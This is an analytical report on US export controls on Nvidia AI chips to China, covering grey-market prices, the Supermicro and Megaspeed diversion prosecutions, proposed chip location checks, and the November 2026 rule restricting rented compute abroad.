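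Grey-market prices are further evidence of this. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, or over $110,000 per chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier. US policy on the H200 became looser over that year, so it can't explain the increase. Growing demand and higher memory prices worldwide may explain part of it, but the price would hardly have stayed so high if Beijing had released the 600,000 chips held just outside the mainland.

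Lack of money does not explain the stockpile either, since a few large companies could have paid for it within months. At $35,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would cost $21 billion, slightly more than Alibaba and Tencent's combined capital expenditure from July to September. They would supply 600,000 H100e, nearly five times what Liang Wenfeng thought DeepSeek needed for a model on the American scale.

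This weakens the claim that US controls alone cause the shortage. It also casts some doubt on Tencent's explanation for its low spending in 2025. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, blamed export restrictions, but Beijing was also discouraging purchases in the second half of the year, and Lau had good reason not to criticise the Chinese government.

Washington still bans sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the ones labs there want most. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan in China in October, and Beijing cannot lower that price by approving imports from Nvidia. It could only ease the pressure on prices by letting in more H200s as substitutes.

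The other is that Beijing may be restricting imports because of the American controls. Washington cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, and Beijing will not want its AI companies to depend on the next licence. This is probably partly right, since Beijing had previously allowed 1.5 million H20s into the country. But China's policy of replacing foreign chips is older than the controls, with the Big Fund dating from 2014. Without the controls, Beijing would probably still have protected its chipmakers, though less strictly while they had so little to offer.

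### Whether to sell

Huang argued for years that American companies should compete in China. In April 2026, he said that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). When BIS eased its policy, Kessler said the sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). The idea is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so selling to them slows the growth of a rival Chinese system.

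Beijing understands this argument too, which weakens it. The Chinese government lets in just enough Nvidia chips for training and reserves as much of the rest of the market as it can for Chinese suppliers. If that continues, China gets the computing power it lacks, while Nvidia gets little of the lasting dependence it hopes for. Defenders of the sales can answer that the most skilled developers work on training, so even a small share of the market keeps them on Nvidia's software.

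Opponents of the sales point out that compute is the input China lacks most, and that a million H200s would provide more than twice as much computing power as all the foreign chips it had legally bought before. Supporters usually reply that the H200 is an old chip, and that under the 50% rule American customers get at least two for every one that goes to China, as well as all the Blackwells. That protects the American lead in total computing power, but it does not address the concern about what a single lab could do, since 125,000 H200s would be enough for the model Liang described.

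A second objection is that factory capacity and memory are scarce, so a chip made for China is one that an American company might have had. The certificates are supposed to prevent this, but the Hong Kong stockpile suggests that they work badly. The chips there have 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory each, or about 85 million gigabytes in total, all of it unused during a worldwide shortage. Nvidia might reply that American customers now want newer chips, but the memory makers could presumably have found other buyers.

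The money is a weak argument for either side. The tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be at most about $600 million, and the sales were around 2% of the revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. Before the restrictions, China had supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue.

Supporters also point out that a licensed chip, unlike a smuggled one, comes with conditions. BIS knows who bought it and can refuse that company the next licence, but this gives BIS leverage only while the company wants one. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, American officials have few ways to check who uses it, and the halt in shipments has removed the threat of withholding more.

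Imported Nvidia chips currently add to China's supply more than they replace Chinese chips, because Huawei and its competitors cannot make enough for their customers. Selling H200s now would help Chinese labs quickly and hurt Chinese chipmakers only a little. If domestic production catches up with demand, imports would replace more Chinese chips, which would strengthen the case for selling, but Beijing will then have even less reason to allow them.

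## Supermicro and Megaspeed: how restricted servers reached China

The US government has never let Nvidia sell its best Blackwell chips in China, but traders there offer servers containing them for sale. These servers usually leave the factory with papers listing a buyer in another country and are then sent on to China, a practice US officials call diversion. The two largest known cases involve Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. US prosecutors have treated the two as connected since 8 December 2026.

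Nvidia often does not know who ends up with its chips. Companies like Supermicro buy the chips, build them into servers, usually eight to a server, and sell the servers to data centres, sometimes through other dealers. Supermicro accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to DIGITIMES. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that diversion probably happened at the level of his "customer's customer's customer".

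### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged two Supermicro managers and a broker with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. They added a fourth defendant in December.

| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the server maker | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
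| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in its Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese businessman who financed purchases and arranged shipping | Fugitive |

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme depended on a front company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives which servers to order. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. False documents named Company-1 as the user so that Supermicro's compliance staff would approve the orders.

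Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of them reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not said how much of the rest did, though some reports treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

They do not say how many chips that was. If each chip cost between $30,000 and $60,000, including its share of the server, $510 million would have bought 8,500 to 17,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would have bought 42,000 to 83,000. A year later, DeepSeek's entire stock was equal to about 20,000 H100s. A few weeks of shipments through one front company may therefore have included almost as much computing power as a leading Chinese lab owned.

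The rush in late April began shortly after Washington stopped sales of the H20, which left Chinese buyers looking for substitutes. Another possible reason is the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to Southeast Asia from 15 May 2025, but the US government dropped it a few days earlier.

Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of replicas that did not work. They later set out some of these replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker putting labels and serial numbers on the replicas.

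### What the December indictment adds

The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Megaspeed for the first time. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. One of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

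Company-1 seems to be a different firm from Megaspeed. The server maker's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, two months before the shipments worth $510 million, but Liaw allegedly kept selling to it. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Liaw asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips each, those servers would hold more than 8,000 chips. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

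If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence that Liaw knew he was evading his own company's hold on Megaspeed. Evading the hold is not by itself a crime under the export rules, because Megaspeed was a Singapore company and could lawfully own the chips there. Prosecutors also have to prove that he knew the servers would go on to China, and Sun could be an important witness to that.

So far only Sun has been convicted in the case, of conspiring to violate the export laws. The accusations against the others are still unproven. Supermicro is not a defendant. In March it put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun, said the alleged conduct broke its rules and promised to cooperate with the government.

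### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reports summarised in Annabelle Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts the number of processors at more than 136,000.

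Nobody has publicly accounted for all of Megaspeed's chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found the count 50,000 too low. If the count was meant to cover the same 136,000 chips, Nvidia had found about 86,000. The other 50,000 are not necessarily in China. They could be in warehouses Nvidia did not know about, or dealers could have sold them to Megaspeed without reporting the sales.

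Nvidia's account of its checks has changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but did not say how many chips that included. It also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed equipment. A visit proves little if nobody opens the boxes or switches on the machines, as the replicas in the Supermicro case show.

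The date Megaspeed lost access to new chips is also disputed. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025, except for spare parts that the Commerce Department later allowed. But Malaysian trade records show that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest chips, the GB300, worth about $787 million. A server maker or dealer may have supplied them from earlier orders, or under another buyer's name, as prosecutors allege happened with the Japanese company.

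Nvidia has given more than one reason for the ban. Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that it was because of bad publicity around a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, a month before the ban. All three could have contributed, but only the refusal to open boxes would suggest that Nvidia itself had seen signs of diversion.

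Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and that it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and promised to find out whether it had. The December charges are against the three men, not Megaspeed, and do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

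On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Sending them goods covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that any chips were diverted. One of the seven, Alibaba's Singapore company Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a financing arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The arrangement is weak evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad when it was made.

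### Huang's resignation and the new rules

Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened, according to the Associated Press. Some US officials believe that Alice Huang was connected to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

The scandal probably sped up enforcement. BIS issued its rule on remote access and put Megaspeed on the Entity List within about two weeks of Huang's resignation, and Congress questioned Huang in early December. But the scandal hardly explains the cases themselves, because the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and the first Supermicro indictment came eight months before the scandal.

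### Other prosecutions

Most of the other known cases are much smaller and use the same few countries.

- In October 2025 the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors in Houston said that the scheme had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.
- In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against four people over exports since September 2023. Prosecutors allege that 400 A100s reached China and that agents stopped two later shipments.
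- In a second case apparently involving Supermicro's machines, three people allegedly conspired from mid-2023 to buy servers and send them to China through Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.
- Taiwanese prosecutors have brought charges over servers with B300 chips. Of 64 that went by way of Japan, the authorities stopped 56 because of problems with the documents, reports Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*. In all, 74 servers reached China, carrying about 590 chips if each held eight.
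- A Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. With eight chips each, they would hold more than 7,000.

Some diverted servers are discovered only after they reach China. One with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, and its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

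Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in these cases because they have many real data centres. An order for 1,000 servers from Malaysia attracts less attention than the same order from a country with no such industry. The cases are not a random sample, though, because they depend on where investigators look and on which smugglers leave enough evidence for prosecutors to charge them.

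### The market inside China

Once a server is in China, it is easy to sell because the sale breaks no Chinese law. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips. It contacted 25 of them, and many said they could supply a few dozen high-end chips a month. Some of the chips came in travellers' luggage. One student told the newspaper he had brought six from Singapore in a suitcase.

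A year later, traders were selling complete servers. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces sold servers that each held eight Blackwell B200s and were ready to plug into a data centre. Each server cost around $490,000, so $1 billion would have paid for about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips.

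The real total was probably well above the $1 billion that the Financial Times gave as a minimum. The $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case reached China during the same three months, and that figure is what the front company paid, before any mark-up in China. If both figures are right, either this one scheme supplied more than half of the trade or, more likely, the newspaper missed a lot of it.

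The buyers include universities as well as start-ups. Connor (2026), in *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network*, describes restricted chips reaching Chinese universities through Southeast Asian trade routes and networks of obscure companies. The largest internet companies take a bigger risk if they buy such chips. Washington could punish Alibaba through its New York share listing or by refusing the licences it wants for H200s. DeepSeek isn't exposed in either way, which may be why Liang Wenfeng could talk to investors about buying "noncompliant chips".

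### What smuggled chips lack

Buyers of smuggled chips get no service from Nvidia, which says it supports only authorised products and calls data centres built from smuggled chips a losing proposition. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but large clusters do need frequent repair. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have more than 800 such faults a year, although a restart clears some of them.

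Chinese workshops now do some of the repairs that official service would otherwise cover. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips. One said it could fix up to 500 a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each. That is cheap compared with the price of a chip, so smuggled chips remain usable without official service, though at a higher cost.

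Unreliable supply is probably a bigger problem for a lab training a large model. The lab needs tens of thousands of matching chips in one place at about the same time, but a dealer may deliver 200 this month and a different type the next. Nvidia's largest systems are also hard to smuggle, because each joins 72 chips in a liquid-cooled rack that weighs well over a tonne and has to be installed by specialists. Eight-chip servers are much easier to hide and resell, and a lab can still train on them if it can get enough of them and the networking equipment to connect them.

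A single seizure or arrest can remove a large part of the supply of restricted servers, so even a lab with enough money can't rely on buying them in large numbers. With an extra 200 million yuan, a lab can probably find ten B300 servers at October's price, but it can't count on finding 1,000 with 100 times as much.

### Why enforcement misses so much

BIS is a small agency for this task. Congress gave it $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, money that has to cover all controlled goods, from machine tools to missile parts. The servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of spring 2025 cost more than twice BIS's budget for that year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

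The Megaspeed investigation was slow as a result, or at least consistent with a shortage of staff. Commerce began it in 2024, but asked Nvidia for sales records only in May 2025 and carried out its on-site check in June, more than two years after Megaspeed had taken its present name. It put the company on the Entity List 17 months after that. (Officials may have held back in order not to disturb the criminal investigation, which the Justice Department now leads.)

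The law also left BIS with little information. Until November 2026 a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could buy the chips without a US licence, so BIS had no application to review and the sellers did most of the checking. The sellers' staff have an incentive to approve large orders. Supermicro's compliance team did put a hold on Megaspeed, but the man accused of getting around the hold sat on Supermicro's board.

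Once the chips are abroad, BIS needs the help of other governments, whose laws may not forbid sending them to China. Singapore has charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers were going. Malaysia did not require permits for exports of American AI chips until July 2025.

Smugglers can also afford to lose many shipments. B300 servers sell in China for more than five times the foreign price, so a trader who buys five and gets one through recovers what he paid for them, not counting transport and bribes. In the Taiwanese case, the smugglers lost 56 of 130 servers. At October's prices, all 130 would have cost about 490 million yuan, and the 74 that arrived would have sold for 1.4 billion. Morales values the servers at $4 million to $5 million each, more than October's Chinese price of about $2.8 million, so the profit may have been larger.

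Seizures alone are therefore unlikely to stop the trade. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent, since the main charge against Liaw carries up to 20 years, but it has little effect on people in China whom American police cannot arrest. Tighter enforcement would still reduce the number of chips reaching China and raise their price, which would hurt start-ups most.

### Proposed remedies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already closed one gap. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access and also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing.

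Licences will give BIS the names of buyers before the chips leave, and would probably have alerted it to a company as large as Megaspeed earlier. But Company-1 allegedly had convincing false papers, and a front company could use similar ones to apply for a licence. Smugglers can also move chips through countries outside the five, such as Japan, which appears in both the Taiwanese case and the December indictment. BIS can add countries to the list, but each addition means more paperwork for honest buyers and more applications for a small agency to review.

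A second proposal is for chips to report their location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. In the most commonly proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes.

The check works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

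greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can only delay a reply, which would not make the chip seem closer. Replica servers could not reply at all, so the check would have exposed the warehouses in the Supermicro case without anyone visiting them.

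The method has several weaknesses. A slow response may only mean a bad connection, and an owner can claim that a chip that doesn't respond is broken or still in its box. Near the Chinese border, in northern Vietnam for example, the measurement is too coarse to show which side a chip is on. A skilled attacker might also extract a chip's secret key and use it to respond from somewhere else. The check also can't recover a chip that has already been diverted. It would mainly help by alerting the seller and BIS within days when a customer's chips stop responding, so that they can refuse the next order. If a company buys chips over two years, as Megaspeed did, that could prevent most of the loss.

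Nvidia has argued against building hidden controls into chips because hackers could exploit a backdoor or a remote off switch. This is a good argument against an off switch, but a location check does not need one. The objection that tracking would hurt sales is harder to answer. The Chinese regulator has already cited American tracking proposals when it questioned the H20, and customers in other countries might also prefer chips without American tracking.

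Another bill from 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines that their information leads to. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, so a tip about shipments worth $510 million could in principle earn somebody $100 million. Brokers, warehouse workers and logistics staff all have to know something about a scheme of that size. But a front company may have no money left to pay a fine, in which case the informant would get nothing. The reward would be most useful against large manufacturers, which have the money to pay fines and the most control over who gets the servers.

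## Renting Nvidia chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can rent Blackwell chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan instead of smuggling them into China. It sends its code and data there over the network and downloads the finished model. Until November 2026 this broke no US law, and the largest Chinese companies did it openly.

### Why renting was lawful and buying was not

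US export law covers the movement of items, such as shipping a server to Malaysia or sending controlled software abroad. When ByteDance rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and belongs to someone else, and only ByteDance's data and the resulting model cross a border. In 2014, BIS confirmed its earlier view that this kind of rental is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

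A seller needs a licence to ship the same chip to ByteDance itself, even if the chip is going to Malaysia. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have restricted renting earlier by attaching conditions to its export licences. It began to do something similar in January 2026, when it required anyone applying to sell H200s to China to list remote users with Chinese parent companies (Bureau of Industry and Security). But licence conditions would not have covered most chips bound for Malaysia or Japan, because those chips needed no licence.

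BIS has little power over who rents Nvidia chips in American data centres, because those chips are not exported. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from the cloud company Oracle. Much less is known about such deals than about those in Asia. Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly prefer to rent in third countries, because Washington can more easily collect intelligence on what they do in the United States.

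### ByteDance in Johor, and three other companies

ByteDance's main foreign base for AI computing is Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, where land and electricity are cheaper. ByteDance rents part of its capacity there from Oracle, which owns the chips. Neither company publishes the number of chips.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, on a plan to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing about 36,000 B200 chips in total. Aolani would get the hardware, worth more than $2.5 billion, from the American server maker Aivres, and ByteDance would use it for research and for its customers outside China. It is unclear how many of the planned chips were running by November.

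Aivres also supplied the servers in a smaller deal that the Journal described in November 2025. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million and rented them to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that trains models for finance and science. According to Tan, Tencent has a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, and Alibaba has trained its latest models in Southeast Asia. The size of Alibaba's rented clusters is not public.

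By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which gives these totals:

| Chinese customer | Owner of the chips | Country | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (plan) | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 36,000 | 82,000 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | Japan | 15,000 | 34,000 |
| INF Tech | Indosat | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,200 |

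The Aolani cluster alone would have four times the computing power that DeepSeek owned in May 2026, and about two thirds of what Liang Wenfeng thought a model on the American scale would take.

Renting also avoids the mark-up on chips in China. Tencent's contract works out at $80,000 per chip, presumably including the building and electricity, while a slightly newer B300 cost about $350,000 on China's grey market in October. Because the owner pays for the hardware, a start-up like INF Tech can use $100 million worth of chips without first raising that much. Renting therefore eased the shortage of money as well as chips, but it can require long commitments. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

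### Which work can be done at a distance

A lab in Beijing can train a model on chips in Johor if the whole run stays there. The two cities are about 4,500 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 45 milliseconds to get there and back, and in practice perhaps 100. That delay would ruin a training run split between them.

A lab can train a model entirely within one rented cluster, where the chips exchange results over fast local links, so it doesn't need to split the work between distant sites. The long-distance connection carries only the training data at the start and the model at the end. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, comes to 60 terabytes, which takes around 13 hours to send at 10 gigabits a second. At the same speed, a finished model of one terabyte comes back in less than 15 minutes. Both transfers are short compared with a training run of two months.

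Images and video take up far more space, but they can be carried on hard drives. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each in their luggage and trained a model on about 300 rented servers there.

Delay isn't much of an obstacle to inference either, though it could be annoying in a voice call.

Chinese law is a bigger obstacle. Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before it sends the personal data of more than a million people out of the country. If Tencent used chips in Osaka to answer its Chinese users' questions, it would be exporting what hundreds of millions of people type. A lab would face the same problem if it used chips abroad to refine a model on its users' conversations or a Chinese bank's records. The Financial Times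 reported in November 2025 that companies have to do this kind of training inside China.

The data rules do much less to stop pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of mostly public text. Pre-training also needs the most chips in one place, so it makes sense for companies to pre-train models and serve foreign users on chips abroad, and to keep Chinese users and their data on chips at home. This is roughly what they have done. A ban on renting would therefore hurt the development of new models much more than the running of existing ones in China.

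### What the new rule covers

The November rule keeps most of BIS's old opinion. Renting out a chip is still not an export in itself, and the rule instead regulates how the chip gets to the data centre. Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" (Bureau of Industry and Security). In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller gains little by not asking. The word "indirect" covers renting through a middleman.

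"Chinese" here means any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau, so ByteDance's subsidiaries in Singapore count as Chinese. A start-up that moved its headquarters out of China and had no Chinese parent apparently would not, although BIS expects data centres to look into who owns and controls their customers. The rule treats other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, the same way.

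A volume of computing power is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for single chips. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ processing performance of one chip

An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. INF Tech's cluster is too large to be exempt, at about seven times the limit, as are Tencent's, at about 45 times, and the planned Aolani cluster, at more than 100 times.

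A cluster just under the limit is still useful. DeepSeek could have trained V3, a leading model of 2024, on 760 H100s in five to six months, instead of about two months on its 2,048 H800s. Liang's American-scale model would need the equivalent of about 165 such clusters. A lab can't reach that scale by renting and connecting many small clusters, because the limit also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Separate small clusters would still work for inference or for many independent experiments.

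The rule separately requires a licence for new chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, so Aolani and Indosat would need one whoever their customers are. Oracle, as an American company, can bring chips into Johor without a licence if the seller files monthly reports, but it needs one to supply ByteDance above the threshold. Tencent's Japanese provider also needs a licence to supply Tencent above the threshold, but not for its location, since Japan is not on the list.

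### Dates, existing contracts and gaps

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and three deadlines follow from it.

- Some shipments that were already on their way can finish their journey without a licence within 30 days, or until about 19 December.
- The public can comment until 19 January 2027, after which BIS may revise the rule.
- Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

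A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which threatens its next chip order. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every year, and few cloud companies could stay in business for long without them, though an operator that already has all the chips it wants might ignore the threat. BIS can also put an operator on the Entity List, which would make spare parts hard to get.

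According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies. If BIS argues that some of these were unlawful all along, operators could face legal consequences as well as the loss of a customer, and the dispute could end up in court.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose. If an operator in Malaysia first serves local banks and later uses the same machines to serve ByteDance, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export.

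Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad in some cases. BIS will consider licence applications case by case and could approve many of them, though it has not said how many it expects to approve. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees next, so ByteDance can keep running TikTok's feed on rented chips. This exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can also train a language model, and the operator would have to know which its customer is using them for.

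The biggest gap is probably that Chinese companies can still rent chips located in the United States, because the rule's licences apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Tan warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. A bill by the New York congressman Michael Lawler would close both routes by adding remote access to the export control law. It has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

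### Objections from cloud companies and host countries

Most of the arguments about restricting rented chips are older than the rule. The case for a restriction is simple. If Chinese labs may not have Blackwell chips because of what they could train on them, it makes little sense to let them train the same models on the same chips in Johor. BIS gives this as its purpose in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

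Cloud companies object to the work of checking customers. A Chinese lab can rent through a shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network and divide its work among several providers. An operator that fails to detect this risks losing its supply of chips, and BIS, which already struggles to police hardware, can't do much of the checking for it. The objection is fair for small customers but less convincing for the ones that matter most, since a customer that rents 15,000 chips for years is hard to misidentify. The threshold spares providers from investigating everyone who rents a few servers.

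Host countries stand to lose investment. Tan expects the Southeast Asian data centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and much of the new capacity was meant for Chinese customers. Governments there may also resent Washington deciding whom data centre companies in their countries can serve, especially since the rule lets American companies import chips without a licence while local competitors have to apply for one. Washington replies that the five countries are where chips have gone missing. The smuggling cases support that, although Brazil has hardly featured in them.

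Another worry is that data centres in the region will adopt Chinese chips and, with them, Chinese technical standards. Few of these chips are available abroad for now, because Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand at home. The worry will be more serious if the chipmakers catch up, and by then the rule will have given some customers a reason to switch.

Nvidia's argument for keeping Chinese developers on American technology is stronger for rented chips than for sold ones. A Chinese lab that rents chips in Johor keeps using Nvidia's software, and the US government can have those chips switched off. But the lab would keep the models it had already trained, so each year of access has a lasting effect.

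Tan also suggests that the United States, which can cut off rented chips only once, might have done better to save the threat until Chinese AI had become more dangerous. China could also retaliate. When Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many weapons, and both sides then backed down. But AI has advanced so quickly in 2026 that it is hard to say what later moment the US government should have waited for. Because it reviews licences case by case, it also still has something to bargain with.

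Cutting Chinese labs off from American cloud companies would also deprive the US government of a possible source of intelligence. These companies can in principle see what their customers run, and US law lets the government demand information from them about foreigners. This source was probably always limited, since labs that worried about surveillance could choose a provider like Aolani over Oracle.

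BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. A rule that comes out of such a dispute may need more correction than most, and companies can ask for changes during the comment period.

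### First reactions, and what to watch for

Within days, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on the company's earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China", and that everyone would have less advanced compute to work with, no matter when they had begun leasing or building abroad (ABC News). Tencent expects its next model to be delayed. Alibaba was still working out the effects and may lower its 20-gigawatt target for data centres.

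Moonshot's prediction is the most specific. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. If release timing depended only on computing power, and each release needed a fixed amount, this would mean that Moonshot does about half its training on those chips. The effect on China as a whole should be smaller, because IFP expects overseas data centres to supply about a third of the country's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Under the same assumptions, losing that third would lengthen a six-month gap to nine months.

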